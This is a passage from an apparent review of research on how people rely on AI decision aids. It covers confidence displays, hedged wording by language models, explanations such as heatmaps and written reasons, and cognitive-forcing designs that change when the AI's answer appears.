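Physicians trusted the list in 151 of 200 readings, although trust was warranted in only 100. Their diagnoses were much more accurate when they had judged the list correctly (54.5%) than when they had not (20.8%). But a physician who already knows the diagnosis can see at once whether it is on the list, so this difference doesn't show that judging the list better would improve diagnosis. The system gave no confidence figure or feedback, so the physicians had little besides their own knowledge of the case to judge the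 list by.

### Percentages, frequencies, colours and dots

The same confidence of 70% can look quite different on the screen.

| Format | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 70% confident | Users may not know what it is a percentage of |
| Frequency | Right 7 times out of 10 on similar cases | Coarser than a percentage, and users must accept that the cases are similar |
| Coloured band | Green | Hides differences within the band and exaggerates those at its edge |
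| Category word | High confidence | The user has to guess where "high" begins |
| Dots | 14 of 20 dots filled | Takes up space |

Zhang and colleagues chose frequencies because earlier research had found that people understand them better than probabilities. The wording also makes clear what the designers counted. But no group in their experiment saw percentages, so the results don't show whether the choice mattered.

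Dot plots are better suited to estimates of an amount, such as the time until a bus arrives. In a dot plot with 20 dots along a time axis, each dot stands for a 5% chance that the bus will come at about that time. If two dots lie to the left of minute eight, a passenger who arrives then has a 10% chance of having missed the bus. In 2018 Fernandes and colleagues asked people to decide when to leave for the stop, using dot plots, other graphs, written probabilities or a single predicted time. They concluded that people make better decisions with dot plots or with cumulative curves, which show the chance that the bus has come by each minute.

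*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) observes that an ideal decision-maker would choose equally well with any of the graphs, because they all contain the full range of predicted times. Any difference in how well people choose with them must therefore come from how well people read and use the graphs. This reasoning doesn't apply to the single predicted time, which leaves out the uncertainty.

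*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that people were less confident in their decisions when an AI forecast came with a graph of its uncertainty than when it came without one. Earlier studies had found the opposite. Lower confidence is not necessarily bad, because participants' confidence was unrelated to how well they performed the task. People should also be less sure of a plan if it is based on an uncertain forecast.

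*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats for chatbot answers. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw a screenshot of one exchange about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers had a high- or low-confidence label, some had the same label in a more prominent bubble, and some had a confidence figure of 85% or 30%. Others had source icons, either alone or with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, and some had none of these.

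Trust was highest with labels and lowest with percentages, but the difference was very small and disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The level of confidence also had little effect. Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap would have been much larger if they had taken 85% and 30% at face value.

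Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, even though they earned the least trust in the experiment.

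Participants' trust fell furthest when a confident answer turned out to be wrong, and Warren and colleagues suggest that designers may do better to show too little confidence than too much. The city-photo experiment gives reason to doubt this, because understated confidence reduced people's accuracy at least as much as overstated confidence did. Warren and colleagues measured opinions of a screenshot rather than decisions, so their experiment can't show which format leads people to rely on a chatbot appropriately.

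A designer also has to choose how much text each mark of confidence covers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual tokens (words or pieces of words), on the relations stated in an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on tokens made people agree with the system more often without helping them detect errors. Marks on relations led people to open fewer links and search the web less, seemingly because they treated the system's account of its doubts as a replacement for checking. Coloured figures had the opposite effect in the car-search experiment, but the obvious way to check a figure there was to ask the same tool again.

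### "I'm not sure, but…"

A language model can also express confidence through its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that opened with a particular phrase.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
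| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may reflect only four people's responses. It is still clear that almost no one relied on the answer when the phrase admitted doubt, while at least half did whenever it expressed confidence. Phrases like these mostly signal either confidence or doubt, with little in between, which makes it hard to convey a confidence of 40%.

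The effects are smaller when people can check the answers. In September 2023, 404 American online workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a search assistant that was wrong half the time. In two groups, the experimenters began a random half of the assistant's answers with an expression of doubt.

| | No doubt expressed | "I'm not sure, but…" | "It's unclear, but…" | No assistant |
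|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the assistant | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person version had effects clearly larger than chance. It raised accuracy by nine points, even though the doubt was unrelated to whether the answer was wrong. This must be because the assistant was so poor that almost any encouragement to look elsewhere would help. People did report searching the web more often after a first-person expression of doubt.

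Random expressions of doubt could lower people's overall accuracy if the assistant were better. Within the first-person group, doubt raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the assistant was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when it was right. If those differences are real and stayed the same with a better assistant, doubt would improve overall accuracy only if the assistant were wrong in more than about a quarter of its answers. People in this group were also less willing to use the assistant in future than people who saw no doubt, but the impersonal wording did not have this effect.

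### What models know and what readers infer

The probability a language model assigns to its answer often indicates the answer's reliability better than the model's prose does. Steyvers and colleagues used this probability as the model's confidence. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia.

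| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did little better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly thought the answers more reliable than they were. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling the difference, so length acts as an unintended signal of confidence.

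In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their actual confidence. They then kept only the readers' estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This simulates a well-designed assistant, since nobody used one whose wording always matched its confidence.

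Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, for much the same reason as in the income experiment. Most readers knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers. When they rejected an answer from the model, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Readers who could consult a library or a specialist might have made better use of the warning.

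An assistant that matches its words to its confidence also needs to use those words as its readers do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 language models what probability they attached to 11 expressions, such as "likely" and "almost certain". The models generally gave higher figures than people do, and the gap was widest for "possible". If a model also chooses its words on this scale, readers will think it is less confident than it is. A further test converted words to numbers and back. Most models were consistent, but a few did no better than chance, so developers would have to test each model before letting it express confidence in words.

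## Explanations shown beside the answer

Users can't tell from a confidence figure, even a well-calibrated one, whether a particular answer is wrong. Designers add explanations to help with this. The display may highlight part of a photo, list the facts that counted most, show similar cases or give reasons in words. Such explanations made people follow the system more often in many experiments, but made them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in only a few.

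### What each type shows

| Explanation | Method | What a reader can infer | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A program covers parts of the image in turn and records how the score changes | The score depended on these areas | "The system found the disease here" |
| Feature weights | A program varies the words or facts and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores | These words or facts moved the score by roughly this much | "These are the causes of the outcome" |
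| Similar cases | A program finds stored cases that the system represents in nearly the same way | The system treats these cases as alike | "The same diagnosis applies to this one" |
| Written reasons | An expert or a language model writes an argument for the answer | Whatever the argument itself establishes | "This is how the system reached its answer" |

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make a heatmap. A program blacks out a 20-by-20-pixel square of the image, reruns the classifier and records how much the score for its original answer changes. It then moves the square ten pixels and repeats the test until it has covered the whole image. Finally, it adds up the changes at each pixel, rescales the totals to between 0 and 1, and colours them.

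Suppose covering the mushroom's cap lowers the score for species A from 0.48 to 0.30, and covering a leaf in the background raises it to 0.60. The program records only the size of each change, so both areas light up on the heatmap, even though the leaf lowers A's score. The rescaling also hides how large the changes were, so the heatmap would look the same if every change were a tenth of the size.

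A heatmap that highlights the cap is weak evidence that the mushroom is A, because a classifier that mistakes B for A probably relies on the cap too. A highlight in an irrelevant area is more informative. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung.

Feature weights suit text and tables. A common method called LIME removes words from a text at random, records the system's score for each altered version, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the system's scores for texts close to the original. People can easily mistake the weights for causes. Marriage may have a large weight in a model's prediction of income, but that doesn't mean marrying would raise anyone's pay.

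Similar cases can mislead users because of how they are selected. If designers show only stored photos with the label the system chose, every example will support its answer, even if many of the most similar photos have a different label.

Among explanations, written reasons look most like an account of how the system reached its answer, but they aren't necessarily one. In an experiment on persuasive explanations described below, researchers prompted a language model to write "pass" or "fail" first and its reasons afterwards, so the written reasons can't have produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters to an engineer looking for faults in the model, but a user deciding a single case may get more from a sound argument, whether or not the model used it.

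### More agreement, whether right or wrong

In early studies, people using a machine made better decisions when its answers came with explanations, which seemed to show that explanations worked. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the machine alone had done better in these studies than people using it, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy.

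They set up tasks in which people and machine were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people online. Those who passed a screening test judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. One group saw its recommendation with a confidence figure. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the law questions.

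On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% when people saw the recommendation and confidence figure, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Adding explanations made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the system was right and lower it when the system was wrong, and these opposite effects were hidden in the averages. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by five points when the system was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than LIME's, so the quality of the explanations was probably not the main problem.

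Bansal and colleagues also tried a display that gave reasons for the second answer as well whenever the system's confidence was low. In each set of reviews, this covered the low-confidence half, which contained seven of the system's eight mistakes. People agreed with the system less often on those reviews, but they were no more accurate overall. This is probably because 18 of the 25 low-confidence recommendations were correct, so people who merely became more doubtful would reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

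One account of these results is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. They trust the system more because it can give reasons, without examining those reasons. The best evidence comes from Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) notes that participants followed the machine significantly more often when it gave explanations, even if their content was random.

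### The cost of checking

The other account treats over-reliance as a choice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the machine's answer.

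A simple model shows how this could work. Let *b* be the value of a right answer, measured in the seconds a person would spend to get it. Let *p* be the system's accuracy, *c* the time it takes to solve the task alone and *k* the time it takes to check the explanation. If solving and checking always give the correct result, the three strategies are worth:

accept = *p* × *b*

solve alone = *b* − *c*

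check = *b* − *k* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

The last term is needed because a person who finds a mistake still has to solve the task. The table uses invented times for a maze. The system is right 80% of the time, and a right answer is worth 100 seconds.

| Task | Accept | Solve alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze (5 seconds to solve, 3 to check) | 80 | 95 | 96 |
| Hard maze, path drawn on it (60 to solve, 5 to check) | 80 | 40 | 83 |
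| Hard maze, written directions (60 to solve, 30 to check) | 80 | 40 | 58 |

In the easy maze, people have little reason to accept the answer blindly, with or without an explanation. In the hard maze, checking the answer is the best strategy when the path is drawn, but written directions take too long to follow. If a right answer were worth twice as much, the advantage of checking the drawn path over accepting the answer blindly would grow from 3 to 23.

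Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated system that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it showed went through a wall.

Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes. They made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected them to help in medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" neither reduced nor increased over-reliance compared with the answer alone, whatever the size of the maze. The lack of an increase counts against the first account, because a sign of competence should have made people follow the system more.

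None of the 15 people shown a display in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer. In a further experiment, people over-relied less when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents rather than one cent. Designers can also try to reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept an answer.

These results show that over-reliance isn't inevitable. But the experimenters had made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a line drawn through a wall. A classifier that confuses two mushrooms may give no such visible sign that it is wrong.

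### Verifiability

Fok and Weld generalise from this difference between mazes and most other tasks. They argue that explanations help a person and a machine together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate. For example, finding a way to colour a complicated map with three colours so that no neighbours match may take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a finished map.

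They list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the machine's answer, and people with the machine did not outperform whichever was better alone, the people or the machine. In five, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and the combination outperformed both. In the other three, the combination also outperformed both, but it did so without explanations too.

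Highlighting a sentence from the source can help readers verify an answer, but it can also persuade them to accept a wrong one. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that says so, the reader can see that the answer is right. If it calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader may accept that label even though the review ends by calling the film terrible.

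A correct answer can also come with a bad explanation. The user may then reject the answer, or avoid that mistake only by solving the problem from the beginning.

An explanation may let users confirm a correct answer but not rule out a wrong one. In a maze, a valid path proves that an exit is open, but a path drawn through a wall doesn't prove that the exit is closed. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them doesn't give the answer. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. No display could help users verify some answers, such as a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime next year.

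The list of 29 comparisons is weaker support than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. They also treat verifiability as a matter of degree, which makes it easy to call an explanation verifiable because it worked. The maze experiments are a better test, since Vasconcelos and colleagues registered most of their predictions in advance.

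### Visual puzzles and law questions

Most experiments show the system's answer and the explanation together, so they can't separate the effects of the two within one decision. In the first of three experiments, Cohen and colleagues showed the answer before the explanation. They gave 27 master's students difficult visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students chose an answer, saw the system's prediction and could change their choice. They then saw either a heatmap or reasons written by a language model, and could change their choice again.

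| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the prediction improved the students' answers but didn't make them more confident. The explanation raised their confidence without improving their answers, and it didn't help them catch mistakes. When the prediction was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

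The screen gave the system's accuracy as about 76%. But the detailed results imply that the system was right in only about 108 of the 206 cases in this analysis (52%), which included only cases where a student had first chosen a different answer from the system's. A system's accuracy can be much lower when it disagrees with users than it is overall.

In the second experiment, 100 students, divided into five groups, each attempted ten puzzles. The system was right on six of the ten, so a student who copied every prediction would have scored 60%. Students without help were right 24.6% of the time, and the four groups with help were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. The differences among those four groups could be due to chance, so adding heatmaps, written reasons or probabilities to the prediction did not clearly improve accuracy.

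When the system was wrong, students who saw written reasons found the right answer in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probability of each option. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

The third experiment used ten law-test questions and 80 students, and the system was again right on six of the ten.

| Display | Accuracy | Agreed when the system was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong |
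|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's reasons | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's reasons | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here a language model's reasons helped students a great deal, whether the prediction was right or wrong. If the reasons had worked only as a sign of competence, students would have corrected fewer mistakes. Students still missed more than half of the mistakes.

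Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit law questions because both are in words, while a reader has to translate a description of shapes back into the picture. This fits the account based on the effort of checking, but the experiments also used different models. ChatGPT-5 wrote the reasons for the law questions, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasons for the puzzles.

The expert's reasons, taken from Bansal and colleagues, helped little in either experiment. They were at most two sentences long, and Bansal and colleagues had written a supporting argument for every wrong option. A short, well-made argument for a wrong answer gives the reader little to check. A model that tries to justify its own mistake at greater length may leave a gap in the argument that readers can see, though neither experiment tested this.

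### Persuasive reasons and predicted profits

Designers can make a language model's explanations as forceful as they want. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income, and write neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. They showed 320 people 20 cases each, with the prediction alone or with an explanation in one of the three styles, and gave the right answer after each case.

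The style of explanation had no measurable effect on accuracy. People followed the system more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The researchers had expected more persuasive wording to raise reliance further, but reliance levelled off, perhaps because people found the extreme versions unconvincing. The extreme versions also slowed people down.

In an unplanned analysis, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often when they came with explanations, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions. The sign-of-competence account would predict this. Fok and Weld would also expect it here, because the participants already had the facts about each student, and no argument built from those facts could show whether the student had passed.

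Jakubik and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, the predicted result of each choice. In their pilot study, 121 people decided whether to grant 12 loans, with advice from a system that was right about eight of them. Some saw only the system's recommendation, some also saw how much weight it gave to facts such as credit score, and some saw the predicted profit or loss.

| Display | Followed wrong recommendations |
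|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.0% |
| With feature weights | 62.5% |
| With predicted outcomes | 70.9% |

The increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). Overall accuracy was about 66% in all three groups. Most of the extra reliance came from cases where the system predicted a loss. The researchers had expected this, because people tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

The predicted profit gave the user no separate evidence for the recommendation, because the system recommended whichever choice had the better predicted result. If the prediction was wrong, the recommendation would be wrong too. The feature weights described the model as a whole and were the same for everyone, so they couldn't reveal a mistake about a particular applicant.

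### Explanations for doctors

Philosophers disagree about how much physicians need explanations, but experiments can test how physicians use them. In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated system, which was right on six of the eight. One of the two things the experiment varied was the type of explanation. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the suspicious area. Others saw a global one, which set the X-ray beside a typical example of the proposed diagnosis and stated that the system worked by such comparisons.

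| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. Their small disadvantage when the advice was wrong could be due to chance. Even if that disadvantage is real, physicians would make more correct diagnoses with boxes than with examples as long as the advice was right more than a quarter of the time.

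But the physicians also accepted both right and wrong advice faster when it came with a box, so the boxes seem to have worked partly by making them less hesitant. The physicians didn't notice any of this and rated the advice about equally useful with either explanation.

Radiologists benefited from boxes mainly when the system's stated confidence was low, and other physicians benefited only when it was high. The other physicians may have been especially impressed by a precise box with a high confidence figure beside it. No group saw the advice without an explanation. Specialists had also drawn the boxes by hand, so a real system's heatmap might be less helpful. In the radiography study by Rainey and colleagues, the system was wrong too often for its heatmaps to help much.

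*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an earlier experiment that compared advice with and without marks on the image. The marks helped physicians who were not radiologists. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment couldn't test whether the marks also made wrong advice more convincing.

In a later trial, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a scan and a short description. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or its step-by-step reasoning followed by a diagnosis.

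Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, 7.2 points more accurate than those shown only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those shown the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's mistakes.

Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, with little from better detection of errors. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% under the standard prompt. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right under every prompt or wrong under every prompt, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, though an advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness. When both the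 diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard answer.

The ranked list did worst on this measure. When its top diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted that diagnosis in 80.0% of cases. These percentages come from only a few cases, which differed between the groups. Still, they don't support the hope that a list with reasons will make doctors compare the alternatives.

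Explanations have mixed effects on doctors' trust. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians had slightly less trust in a system that showed feature weights than in a standard clinical score.

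*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that doctors trusted a system slightly more when its reasons matched their own. The correlation was 0.087, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

### When explanations have helped

Explanations have helped most when they point people to something they can check for themselves. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw the system's explanations reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on diseased and healthy images) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who used the system without explanations. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased images, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. A radiologist who knows what the system reacted to can look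 there and decide that it is harmless.

The explanation also has to expose the kind of mistake the system makes. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about a system that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions but not the reasoning that led from the lesions to the stage, so it might not expose an error if the system marked every lesion correctly but assigned the wrong stage.

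People need enough knowledge to recognise a good reason. Psychologists have found the same in groups, where a member with the right answer can convince the others only if they know enough to follow the demonstration. People also need time and a motive to check, as the bonuses in the maze experiment showed.

If a system is much more accurate than its users, explanations can raise the users' accuracy even when they don't check the answers, because explanations make people follow the system more often. This helps when doctors would otherwise reject good advice, though showing them a record of the system's accuracy might help just as much.

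Mushroom identification may be a favourable case for explanations. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues in which explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking task at an art festival. An app that ranks A first could show which visible feature separates A from B, such as the colour of the gills, and prompt the walker to turn the mushroom over. The walker could check this difference in a field guide and then look at the gills, which may not have been visible to the classifier.

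## When the answer appears and what the user does first

A mushroom identification app could ask a walker about the gills before it names a species. The name would be the same, but the walker would already have turned the mushroom over to look. Designers can time an answer in at least six ways, which differ in what the user knows when deciding and in how long the decision takes.

| When the answer appears | What the walker knows when deciding | Cost in time |
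|---|---|---|
| At once | The app's answer, plus anything the walker still checks | Least |
| After the user commits to an answer | The walker's own answer and the app's | An unaided look at every mushroom |
| On request | The walker's own impression, and the app's answer if the walker asked for it | One tap, when wanted |
| After a delay | The app's answer, plus anything the walker noticed while waiting | The delay, every time |
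| Only when the system is confident | The app's answer, or the fact that the app was unsure | An unaided look at the doubtful cases |
| Never, with evidence shown instead | Reasons for and against each species | Reading and weighing the evidence |

Cognitive forcing includes requiring users to commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's, to ask for the machine's answer, or to wait for it. The term comes from medicine, where it refers to techniques that interrupt a quick judgement and make a person reason about the case. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are older examples.

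### Thinking before the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested these three designs in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals; in the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

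| | No system | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people who worked without the system still did far better on the meals that the system got wrong. The experiment found no measurable difference between the designs, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

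Forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The averages imply that when the suggestion was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. On those rough figures, forcing increases correct answers only if the system is wrong more than about one time in five.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though chance could explain both differences. When the system was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they trusted and liked most. The trade-off between over-reliance and popularity seems real but modest. It could matter more outside the laboratory, where people can stop using an app that annoys them.

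Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and divided participants at the median. They conclude that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and they worry that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. Their evidence is mixed. When the suggestion was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, nearly the same gain. Only the high group clearly improved at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, and its success rate rose only from 2% to 11%. Oddly, it was also the high group that trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

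Researchers have since applied cognitive forcing to other tasks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies it to writing with AI and warns that too much interruption can harm performance or trust.

### Specialists who diagnose first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of when users see a system's output. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the output immediately. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then clicked to reveal the output and could change their answers. The output showed a confidence figure for every finding and a red triangle beside any finding at 60% or above.

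Radiologists who immediately saw the output reported 71% of the flagged findings, while those who diagnosed first reported 65%. Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% threshold shows what the triangle added.

| System's confidence | Reported when output came first | Reported when diagnosis came first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

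The radiologists who diagnosed first hardly changed anything after seeing the output, so their 15-point rise must mostly reflect differences between the images. The other group's rise was 28 points, which suggests that the triangle accounts for roughly 13 of them. The triangle had almost no influence for findings that needed urgent care.

Diagnosing first protected the radiologists from the system's mistakes, but it also kept them from benefiting when it was right. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the system. The system was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw the output immediately and 90% for those who diagnosed first. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but neither group made much use of the more accurate system.

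To the researchers' surprise, diagnosing first took no longer on average. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. The radiologists who diagnosed first found the output useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and felt that it slowed them down more. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people resent reopening a case they have just finished. Their untested proposal is to show the output immediately but ask for written reasons only when a radiologist rejects a very confident result on a critical finding, which would limit the extra work to a few cases.

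### Evidence for and against, without an answer

In all these designs the user can still see the machine's answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that for some decisions the system should recommend nothing. The user chooses a hypothesis, and the system shows evidence for and against it. In Miller's sketch of a skin-lesion display, the system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the display lists the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the lesion's asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin images.

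Miller's argument is based on how experts reason. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept every option open did little better. The best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A display that justifies the machine's answer doesn't help users look for evidence against that answer.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into arithmetic with a measure called weight of evidence:

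weight of evidence for *h* = log [P(feature | *h*) ÷ P(feature | not *h*)]

Suppose that 80% of mushrooms of species B have pink gills, compared with 10% of the other candidates. Pink gills multiply the odds of B by eight, so their weight is log 8, or 2.08. If 30% of B and 60% of the others have a ring on the stem, a ring halves the odds, so its weight is −0.69. Together, the two features multiply the odds by four if they are independent.

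If all the candidates were equally likely to begin with, the one with the highest total evidence is also the system's prediction. Users who see the evidence for every candidate can therefore still work out the recommendation by adding it up.

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The system was wrong about six of the houses.

| Display | Gave the system's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when it was right |
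|---|---|---|
| Prediction with its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Showing users evidence for all three prices instead of a recommendation reduced over-reliance by about 21 points and raised under-reliance by about seven. Users took no longer, and the probabilities they stated were slightly more accurate. But evidence can also mislead. In a smaller follow-up, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium, although the actual price was high.

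### Withholding accurate advice

One objection to Miller's proposal is that it withholds advice that is usually right. Based on the house-price figures, the evidence display would produce more right answers only if the system were wrong in at least 24% of cases, even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then chose the right price. The Microsoft diagnostic system discussed earlier was wrong in 17% of its difficult cases, so hiding its diagnosis would lead to more mistakes if doctors behaved like the people judging houses.

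Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for high-volume decisions, and limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. This only partly answers the objection, because rejecting accurate advice also does the most harm when the stakes are high. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

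Later experiments have had less favourable results than the first. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The table gives their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

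| Display | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
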